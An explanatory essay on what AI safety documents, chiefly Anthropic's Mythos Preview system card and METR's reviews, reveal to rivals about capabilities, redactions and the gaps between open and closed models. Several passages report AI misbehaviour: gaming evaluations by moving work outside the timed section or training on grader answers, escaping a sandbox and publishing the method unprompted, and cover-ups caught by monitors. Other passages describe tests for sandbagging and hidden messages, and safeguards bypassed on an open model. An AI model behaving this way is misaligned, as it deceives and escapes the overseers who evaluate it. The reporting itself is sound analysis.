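# What published AI safety research reveals about a developer's capability frontier

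## Why a safety paper may tell a rival how far its author has got

A safety publication is any public document about the dangers of an AI model or the safeguards around it, such as a research paper, risk report or system card. Developers issue system cards to report a particular model's test results, risks and safeguards. Much of the content of safety publications comes from capability evaluations, in which testers check whether a model can do something dangerous or strategically important, such as breaking into a computer network. The results help people manage the danger, but because they are public, they also show rivals how good the model is. A rival here is a competing company or state that can change its own plans after reading them.

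In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about safety measures, which he thought plausibly good, from openness about capabilities, which he thought might tighten the competition between developers. Several American states have since made some disclosure compulsory, so whether disclosure helps rivals is now a question for lawmakers as well as companies.

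### What developers publish, and why

The most urgent reason to publish is to warn defenders. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers need to know before someone else's model finds the same flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats this as the standard case and opens with the example of the American developer Anthropic announcing its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview.

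Developers also want outsiders to find their mistakes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein had private access, so the case supports outside scrutiny more than it supports publication. A developer may also publish so that customers and regulators see it as the most responsible in the industry, or to help it hire. Bostrom pointed out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their standing with peers and future employers. This gives a company a self-interested reason to be open.

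Companies still keep a lot of their safety work unpublished. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several possible explanations, including competition, worry about hazardous information and the effort of writing up results. It also warns that a company may release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer, and that researchers elsewhere waste effort on problems someone has already solved.

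State law also requires some developers to disclose safety information. California passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) after the governor vetoed a broader bill from the 2024 session. The California State Assembly's committee analysis called the newer bill "very light-touch" and based on transparency. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before or when it deploys such a model, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

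Legislators chose disclosure because they knew too little to do much else. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits. The California law leaves risk management to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies some power to check.

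The law's drafters had rivals in mind, at least in part, when they allowed developers to redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, listed trade secrets and security among the interests that people weigh against transparency.

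### Released and unreleased models

A developer's capability frontier is the most advanced things its best models can do, including models it has not released. Once a model is on sale, a rival can buy access and run its own tests, so the system card mostly saves the rival some work. But a rival cannot test a model that only the developer's staff use.

California's law works in roughly the same way. A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available for others to use. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the office must restrict who sees them. A rival therefore learns relatively little about unreleased frontier models from this law. It learns more when a developer volunteers the information, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

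Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more voluntarily. One of the four disclosures they would prioritize is a broad account of how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. They think all four carry minimal risk for the companies, which is surprising for this one. Policymakers may well need to know how far unreleased models have moved beyond released ones, but that is also one of the first things a competitor would want to know.

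### The relative-gains objection

The idea of relative gains, which comes from the study of international relations, is that a state or firm may judge an exchange by who gains more rather than by whether both gain. Suppose a leading firm can publish a warning that is worth 5 to itself and 5 to a follower, because it reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt them both. The follower gains another 3 by learning where the leader stands. A leader that counted only its own gain would publish, but one that cares about its position may keep quiet because the follower would gain 3 more than it would.

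The objection holds only if three things happen in order. First, the publication reveals a level of capability, either directly through a test score or indirectly through experiments that would make no sense without a model of a certain strength. Next, the rival revises its estimate of the capability gap, the distance between the leader's capability and the follower's. For example, it may have believed it was six months behind and now believes it is twelve. Finally, the new estimate changes what the rival does. It might bring forward a training run or move staff into capability work. A decision to speed up after learning of another's progress is called pursuit here. The rival might also cut the safety testing that delays its releases.

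Any of these steps can fail. The model in the paper may be an old one. The rival may have known already, or may lack the money to speed up. The news can also have the opposite effect. A rival that learns it is hopelessly behind might stop trying to catch up. It might also show restraint by slowing or stopping capability work, or by keeping up safety spending, even though this puts it at some competitive disadvantage. A rival that learns the gap is smaller than it feared might feel less pressure to rush, or might be encouraged to speed up. The objection needs a claim about how rivals behave, beyond the fact that they read system cards.

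In a standard picture of the AI race, news of a rival's progress gives a developer little reason to act differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain) as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, and it means that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. News about the other side therefore cannot change the decision to race. It might change how hard a side races, but the model cannot show this because it includes only two options.

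Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think each side can influence what the other does. If they are right, each side's beliefs about its rival matter much more, and so does anything that changes those beliefs. A paper that makes its author look as if it is racing could do harm even if the capability it describes is unimpressive.

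People often confuse this worry with another, that a safety method may itself make models stronger. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. It served as a safety technique and also made models perform better. A rival could copy such a method without learning anything about the developer's best model. A test score may reveal how far the developer has got, even though it gives the rival no method to copy. The two worries therefore call for different precautions. A developer worried about revealing its position can demonstrate a technique on a small public model and leave its frontier model out of the paper, but a rival can still use the technique.

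### Which safety research rival states could share

The most systematic treatment of these risks concerns joint research between states, which differs somewhat from publication. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names four risks of cooperation: it could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared system.

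The third risk on the list, exposure of information, concerns strategic technology outside AI. To estimate what an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail, and few governments would want a rival involved in that work. The fact that a developer's models have reached a certain level does not obviously belong in this category, and it does not fit neatly under the second risk either, where the rival benefits from research results or from access to knowledge and resources. The relative-gains objection to safety publications falls somewhere between the two.

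The paper then discusses the risks in four areas of research, using argument and examples rather than measurements. The main test is whether a project has to produce or share new knowledge about a system, or can keep to what both sides already know.

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. It does well on this test because the parties can agree in advance which claims to check. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Shared protocols, such as common standards for reporting incidents, also do well because they mostly record what the parties already know. Both still carry some risk. For example, inspectors in a data centre might notice what security systems it has.

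Bucknall and colleagues judge shared infrastructure and evaluations to be harder, although they do not say that rivals should avoid them. Computing clusters and software built for safety research can serve other research too. In evaluations, testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a partner could use the same techniques to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a target to anyone who wants that ability. Tests of cyber-offence may require secrets, but tests for false or biased content generally do not.

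This is awkward for safety publications because evaluation is the harder area and evaluation results fill so much of a system card. But conclusions about joint research apply only loosely to publishing. A developer can publish a score and withhold the test questions and techniques, which removes most of the paper's concerns about evaluations. The paper's scheme barely addresses the score itself, which is still disclosed.

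### Sharpens, calms or adds little

Even some people who want more disclosure think it can intensify the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer publicly revealed that it had shifted a large amount of computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own internal research. A literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues on publication policy for AI laboratories lists hype and worse race dynamics among the indirect ways findings can add to catastrophic risk. In Ding's formal model, a rival that fully believes a warning sometimes accelerates anyway.

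These arguments are about what competitors might do. Charnock and colleagues still think developers should disclose some information. They would give sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a delay, release only summary figures on computing power, and keep the rest in confidential reports. On their account, the danger depends largely on who receives the information and when.

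The opposite view, drawn from arms control, is that disclosure can reduce the risk of conflict, because states that cannot see each other's capabilities may misjudge them and end up in a conflict that neither side wanted. States use confidence-building measures to reduce hostility and avoid escalation through misunderstanding. Cold War examples include crisis hotlines and invitations to observe military exercises. In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on such measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) includes system cards among them.

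The same reasoning applies to a technology race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a competitor that wrongly thinks it is behind may start a dangerous race that accurate information would have prevented. In their formal model, however, openness can also raise the risk when rivals discover that they are close to each other.

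Shoker and colleagues admit that states dislike agreements that require much transparency about national capabilities. They therefore treat safety and performance as separate lines of research, so that developers can share safety work and withhold performance work. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that publishing reveals a developer's methods. It works less well for the worry that publishing reveals its level of capability, since a system card that describes what a model can do is partly a report on performance.

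The remaining position is that disclosure gives rivals little information they wouldn't get anyway. Bostrom noted in 2017 that leading companies regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and that staff and interns took ideas with them when they changed employers. Developers already publish benchmark scores with each major release for commercial reasons, whatever they say about safety. Secrets about unreleased models also last only a limited time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others after a deployment lag. If so, a safety paper mainly lets a rival find out sooner.

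Even a brief period as the only developer to know that something is feasible can be profitable, as Bostrom also observed, and a leader that publishes early gives up some of that time. How much it loses depends on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted and whether a rival could do anything useful with the extra time.

Choosing between these positions requires evidence about what a rival learns from a safety publication that it did not already know and could not soon have found out, and about what the rival then does.

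## What safety documents disclose about capabilities, fears and limits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. It was the company's first system card for a model it was holding back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is worth reading as a rival's analyst would, because only a limited group of partner organisations could use the model, and only for cybersecurity work.

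The firmest facts in the card are dates. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The card came out six weeks later, so a rival that judged Anthropic by Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, had been underestimating it for at least that long. Rivals could not test a Mythos model themselves until June, when Anthropic released one to the public (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). The card therefore gave them about nine weeks' notice.

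### Scores beside older models

Anthropic reports most results next to those of older Claude models. Because customers can use the older models, a rival can run Opus 4.6 and its own best model through the same public test to see how its model compares with Anthropic's. CyberGym, for instance, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a short description. A rival model that scores 0.70 is slightly above Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos Preview on that skill.

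| Test in the Mythos Preview card | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws reproduced (CyberGym) | – | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Average speed-up of code that trains a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Best speed-up of a low-level computing routine | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Complex tests passed by a newly written compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Critical failures in biologists' protocols, out of 18 (fewer is better) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

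Mythos Preview leads every row of the table. Opus 4.6, the newer of the two older models, did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the four tests where the table lists both. Individual scores evidently vary a good deal from one model to the next, so an analyst should put more weight on Mythos Preview leading every row than on the size of any one margin.

Results also depend on the software around the model. On the computing routine, Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) and 427× with an experimental one, which is higher than Mythos Preview's 399×. A rival that attributes the 399× to the new model alone is therefore missing much of what produced it.

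To reduce noise, Anthropic combined hundreds of tests into one number. It adapted an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to its best scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the date as before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 across the three dates Anthropic used.

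A rival can be fairly confident from this that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but much less confident about how much. The trend line includes few models, and few of the tests were hard enough to measure the newest one precisely. Most of the tests are also internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the calculation, and Anthropic warns against comparing its numbers with Epoch AI's public ones.

### Scores that come out too low or too high

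Many of the errors in the card understate capabilities. Outside testers had an early version of the model and limited time. In their cyber tests, its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could generate, and on research tasks, time limits restricted how many experiments it could run. Anthropic labels both sets of results as lower bounds. It also found that a bug had cut the amount of text some models could handle in its research tests, and that graders of an older hacking benchmark had marked successful answers wrong. A rival that treats a lower bound as a best estimate will underestimate how far it is behind Anthropic.

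Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. When asked to speed up training code, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the work outside the section that the evaluators were timing. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check the top scores. Reporting the best result that any version achieved, including versions without safeguards, inflates scores more subtly. The practice is sensible for judging danger, but perhaps no single version could do everything the scores suggest.

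Some tests have also become too easy to measure the full extent of a model's abilities. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 hacking challenges from the public benchmark Cybench in all ten attempts. A rival can infer from a perfect score that the model is at least that good, but not how much better it might be. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete has the same limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's result for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could measure.

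Anthropic once used its automated research tasks to show that a model was too weak to speed up AI research. It now reports that Mythos Preview beats top human performance on all of them. But in its own table, the model scored 77.2% on the compiler task, below the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of skilled human work.

As it runs out of such tests, Anthropic relies on staff surveys, trends and examples from daily work. These are harder to compare between companies. They may also interest a rival more, because they describe how Anthropic uses its models.

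### Trials with human biologists

Anthropic also ran trials with people, because a high score on biology questions does not establish that a model would help somebody make a weapon. In one trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that the scientific literature already describes. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have called an average below 1.8 notable, and no participant produced a complete protocol.

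The direction of this result is believable, but the groups were tiny and worked under different conditions. The people using Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. That may be why Opus 4.5 appears to have helped more than Opus 4.6.

The other evidence from human participants suggests a modest gain. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and seemed likely to work, and they judged the results similar to those from earlier models. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

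Probably the most informative biological test for a competitor had no obvious connection to weapons. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had asked 57 strong job candidates to analyse a little experimental data and design better biological sequences. Mythos Preview's average score fell in the top quarter of the candidates' scores, but below the best. The task was unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. A rival cannot rerun the test, but it learns from the result that Anthropic's general-purpose model could compete with specialists on a few hours of well-defined work.

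### Thresholds and the reasons given for them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The threshold that matters most in a race is the one for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but was less confident than it had been for any earlier model.

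A rival might take this as an upper limit on how fast Anthropic was moving, though not a firm one, because the judgement rests mainly on the impressions of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and thought that survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and how it framed the questions.

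Anthropic disclosed more in defending its verdict than in the verdict itself. Because its progress had visibly accelerated, it had to show that AI was not the cause. It wrote that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped them much. It withheld the details as sensitive but gave outside reviewers somewhat more information.

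This may be the most useful passage in the card for a competitor. It reveals that Anthropic's researchers had found something that improved their models unusually fast, and that a rival's researchers might find it too. The card gives no hint of the method, but Bostrom's point that it is valuable to know something is feasible still applies. The inference is still tentative, because Anthropic itself calls this the evidence it is least able to back up in public.

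In the same defence, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that overall progress had still risen by less than a factor of two, because ideas need computing power as well as labour, and that a doubling would require roughly ten times as much uplift. A response from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts the requirement far lower, at about a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work.

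As a simple model, suppose the speed of progress equals the productivity gain raised to a fixed power. If doubling that speed takes a 40-fold gain, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast. If it takes only a fivefold gain, the power is about 0.43, and the same fourfold gain makes progress 1.8 times as fast. A rival that sees only the published "4×" could arrive at either estimate.

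Thresholds can also conceal how close a developer has come to them. According to the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning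 threshold.

Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training to produce known biological weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway. Under its process, Anthropic may say less about whether a model has crossed a biological threshold once the matching protections are in place, so rivals and the public can learn less about the capability when a model is better protected.

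### What the choice of tests gives away

A developer seldom spends weeks testing for something it thinks impossible, so even the table of contents of a safety document can show what the developer considers possible. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability, but the model's system card has only seven pages on cyber capabilities, with further detail in a separate post. About 90 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

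Many of those 90 pages concern whether Anthropic can still trust its measurements. Its researchers checked whether the model hid messages in its written reasoning, deliberately did badly in tests of dangerous abilities, noticed when it was being tested, or could misbehave so rarely that a monitor would miss it. Few of these questions would be worth asking about a weak model, so a rival can infer that Anthropic believes its models are approaching the point where such behaviour is possible.

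The existence of a safety test is evidence only of what a developer believes, and developers often test for a capability before their models have it. Anthropic's test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser grew out of work in which Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. At that stage, the effort mainly reflected what Anthropic expected. Mythos Preview later did far better than the older models, which showed that Anthropic had a model with the capability. Company policy also requires some tests, so their inclusion is poor evidence of what currently worries staff.

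Anthropic held the model back from its own staff for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, because signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. This change in procedure is better evidence of alarm than another item on a list of tests, because it delayed the company's use of its best model by a day.

### What the failures give away

Developers have a reason to advertise strengths, so their admissions of weakness are somewhat more credible. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview struggled to manage week-long ambiguous tasks, understand the organisation's priorities, check its own work and follow instructions. They also criticised its taste in research.

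The card illustrates this with sessions from daily work. In one, a user who asked for a technical tutorial kept finding factual errors in it, even after telling the model to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments on a piece of code, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic had employed several people full-time for months to fix such problems and did not expect better prompting to solve them. A competitor can learn from this where Anthropic has been spending effort and what it had failed to solve by April.

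Outside tests fit the pattern. Given an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do as much as Mythos Preview did. The model missed the remaining insight partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. The biologists had complained of similar faults, such as needlessly complicated plans and guesses stated as firmly as facts. Because people in unrelated fields found similar weaknesses, an analyst can be reasonably confident that the weaknesses are general.

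The limits are more specific in cybersecurity. The model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though the simulation had no active defenders. The model failed in a simulated industrial environment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer for testing). These failures show what it could not do in April 2026 on a fixed budget, and the frontier has presumably moved since.

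Incidents of bad behaviour also show what a model is able to do. When a tester told an early version of one model to escape from a restricted computer, it succeeded, then published details of the escape without being asked. A less able model could not have misbehaved in this way. Reassuring statistics can reveal the scale of a developer's monitoring. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of its coding tool. To have found any at that rate, it must have scanned more than a million transcripts.

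Anthropic picked the examples itself. It chose failures that were representative and "straightforward to share", which excludes any failure that would have revealed a valuable project.

### How much of its own research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures that no outsider could have obtained by testing a model. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and where its computing power goes. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

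Epoch AI's scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 model-development tasks sampled from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation.

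Anthropic calls the system a prototype. Its results could be inaccurate because the company's own model did the grading and because written records may overrepresent work that gets documented. The figure is also a share of work, which makes it a poor measure of speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude cut that time to zero while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true effect could be much larger. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate Anthropic's research speed-up from its published code figures and acknowledged that colleagues disagreed with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

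The rise over six months is more informative than the level, because a grader's bias could explain the rise only if it had changed a great deal in that time. A rival with comparable models can also take the same measurement of its own research. If it finds that AI leads only 5% of that research, it may conclude that it is using its models badly, which is easier to fix than having a weak model.

Anthropic published its oversight figures to reassure readers, but they also give rivals useful information. Its live monitor examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. The total gives a rival some idea of how heavily Anthropic relies on agents. Safety research used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves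 both safety and capability.

Anthropic had a motive for publishing evidence of rapid automation, because it supported its chief executive's call for a coordinated slowdown. Chow notes that critics have dismissed the company's warnings about self-improving AI as marketing, which would be a second motive. An analyst should take into account that both motives favour publishing large numbers, though the numbers may still be accurate.

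### Redactions and omissions

The card contains very little about how Anthropic built Mythos Preview. Its account of training mentions a web crawler, public and private datasets, text from other models, and further training to shape the model's behaviour. It doesn't give the architecture, parameter count or computing power, so it would be of almost no use to a competitor who wanted to copy the model.

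Some of the example sessions have visible gaps. In the faulty tutorial, Anthropic removed the name of the technique its production models use but left in the statement that the tutorial's main argument did not apply to those models. A specialist could perhaps narrow down which technique it is, but most readers will learn only that Anthropic withheld the name.

Anthropic redacted far more from an outside assessment later in the year. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI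 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is unusually direct evidence on the relative-gains objection. Anthropic, a leading developer, removed material from a safety assessment because it decided that rivals could use it, but let METR publish the conclusion. The redactions therefore hide methods that a rival could copy but not Anthropic's pace of progress, which is what would make a rival feel it was falling behind. Anthropic may consider disclosing its pace harmless, or may want people to know it.

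Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but evidence can also be left out without a visible mark. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed the February risk report, listed no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked for comment. It did find that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring. A reader without METR's access would struggle to tell what was missing. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so that someone outside the company could judge what it had cut. If people trust the reviewer, such arrangements let them rely on a conclusion without giving rivals the evidence for it.

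### Other developers

METR's published 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation for METR, wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in 2026 were much more extensive. But METR was assessing a particular model at OpenAI and the inner workings of a research organisation at Anthropic, and a developer that lets reviewers see more has more to redact. The difference in redactions therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is the more secretive company.

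A joint report reveals less about each company than separate reports would. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside those companies. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used. Such a report can show a government what the leading developers have in common while giving competitors less help in ranking them.

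Chinese developers' public remarks about automated research have been vaguer. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year, and that developers could already see a practical path to it. An American analyst can learn from this that at least one Chinese developer is working in the same direction as Anthropic. But the remarks Chow reports include no share of research that AI performs, no threshold and no list of failures, so they give little help in estimating the capability gap. They differ from Anthropic's card partly because Luo was giving a conference speech to policymakers and investors, not writing a safety document. The difference is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers disclose less in their own safety documents.

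## How much a rival could learn without the safety papers

A competitor can test any model on sale by signing up as a customer. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), the competitor can download the model without an account. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) studied GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese rival Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they reported that it could build complete software exploits by itself, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

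Independent testers save rivals much of the work of measuring a competitor's model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October 2026. Willison noted the same day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already given it 55 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5.

A rival can also train its own model on answers from a leader's model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent could let Chinese and open-model companies make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined.

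### Sources that reach unreleased models

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best public models can do tasks that take a bit over an hour with an 80% success rate. It offers only an expectation for the best internal models, because outsiders can't test them.

Leaks sometimes reveal more. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, leaked information pointed to a new tier of models called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus models. A rival that believed the leak would have known that Anthropic had built a larger model and considered it better, but could not have worked out from that alone how much better it was or which skills had improved.

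An engineer who moves to a competitor may know which experiments worked and how strong the next model is. A contract can forbid taking documents, but the engineer will still remember that an approach succeeded. This knowledge mostly helps companies that hire from the same pool of people, and it soon goes out of date.

A rival can learn much less about any particular model from investor filings, but it can use the spending and revenue figures in them to estimate how much computing power the developer can afford.

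Espionage could in principle expose everything, including the methods that developers redact. Outsiders can't tell how much it does expose, so they can't easily check any claim that a rival state already knows what is in a safety paper. Stolen evidence might also be hard to interpret. METR saw the material that Anthropic later redacted from the October assessment, and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

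### How far behind the best open models are

Most outside estimates of the capability gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models over time on a common scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

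Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level, so Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The gap between open-weight and closed models seems wider in cybersecurity. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. Between January and May 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's general index was four months.

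The simplest explanation for the difference is that followers catch up faster in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A developer can also widen the cyber gap on purpose. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured that model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. This can't explain Epoch AI's October figure, which is for a Zhipu AI model, but it is a reason to doubt that Kimi K3.1 Pro closed the cyber gap.

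Estimates of the cyber gap vary with the date and the models tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. A developer can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may make a follower look closer than it is. The private figure is probably more accurate, although it comes from only eight tests.

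The size of the gap also depends on which dates and models are counted. Raschka's gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. It would have been 52 days at launch, rather than 64, if he had counted from the day customers could first use Kimi K3.1 Pro. He also ignores closed models that the public can't use. Epoch AI's cyber index has included one such model, Mythos Preview, which only selected partners had at first. Counting a model like that from its announcement can add up to nine weeks to a gap.

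Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the company released its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. If that delay were typical, a follower three months behind the public frontier would be more than six months behind what the leader was using internally.

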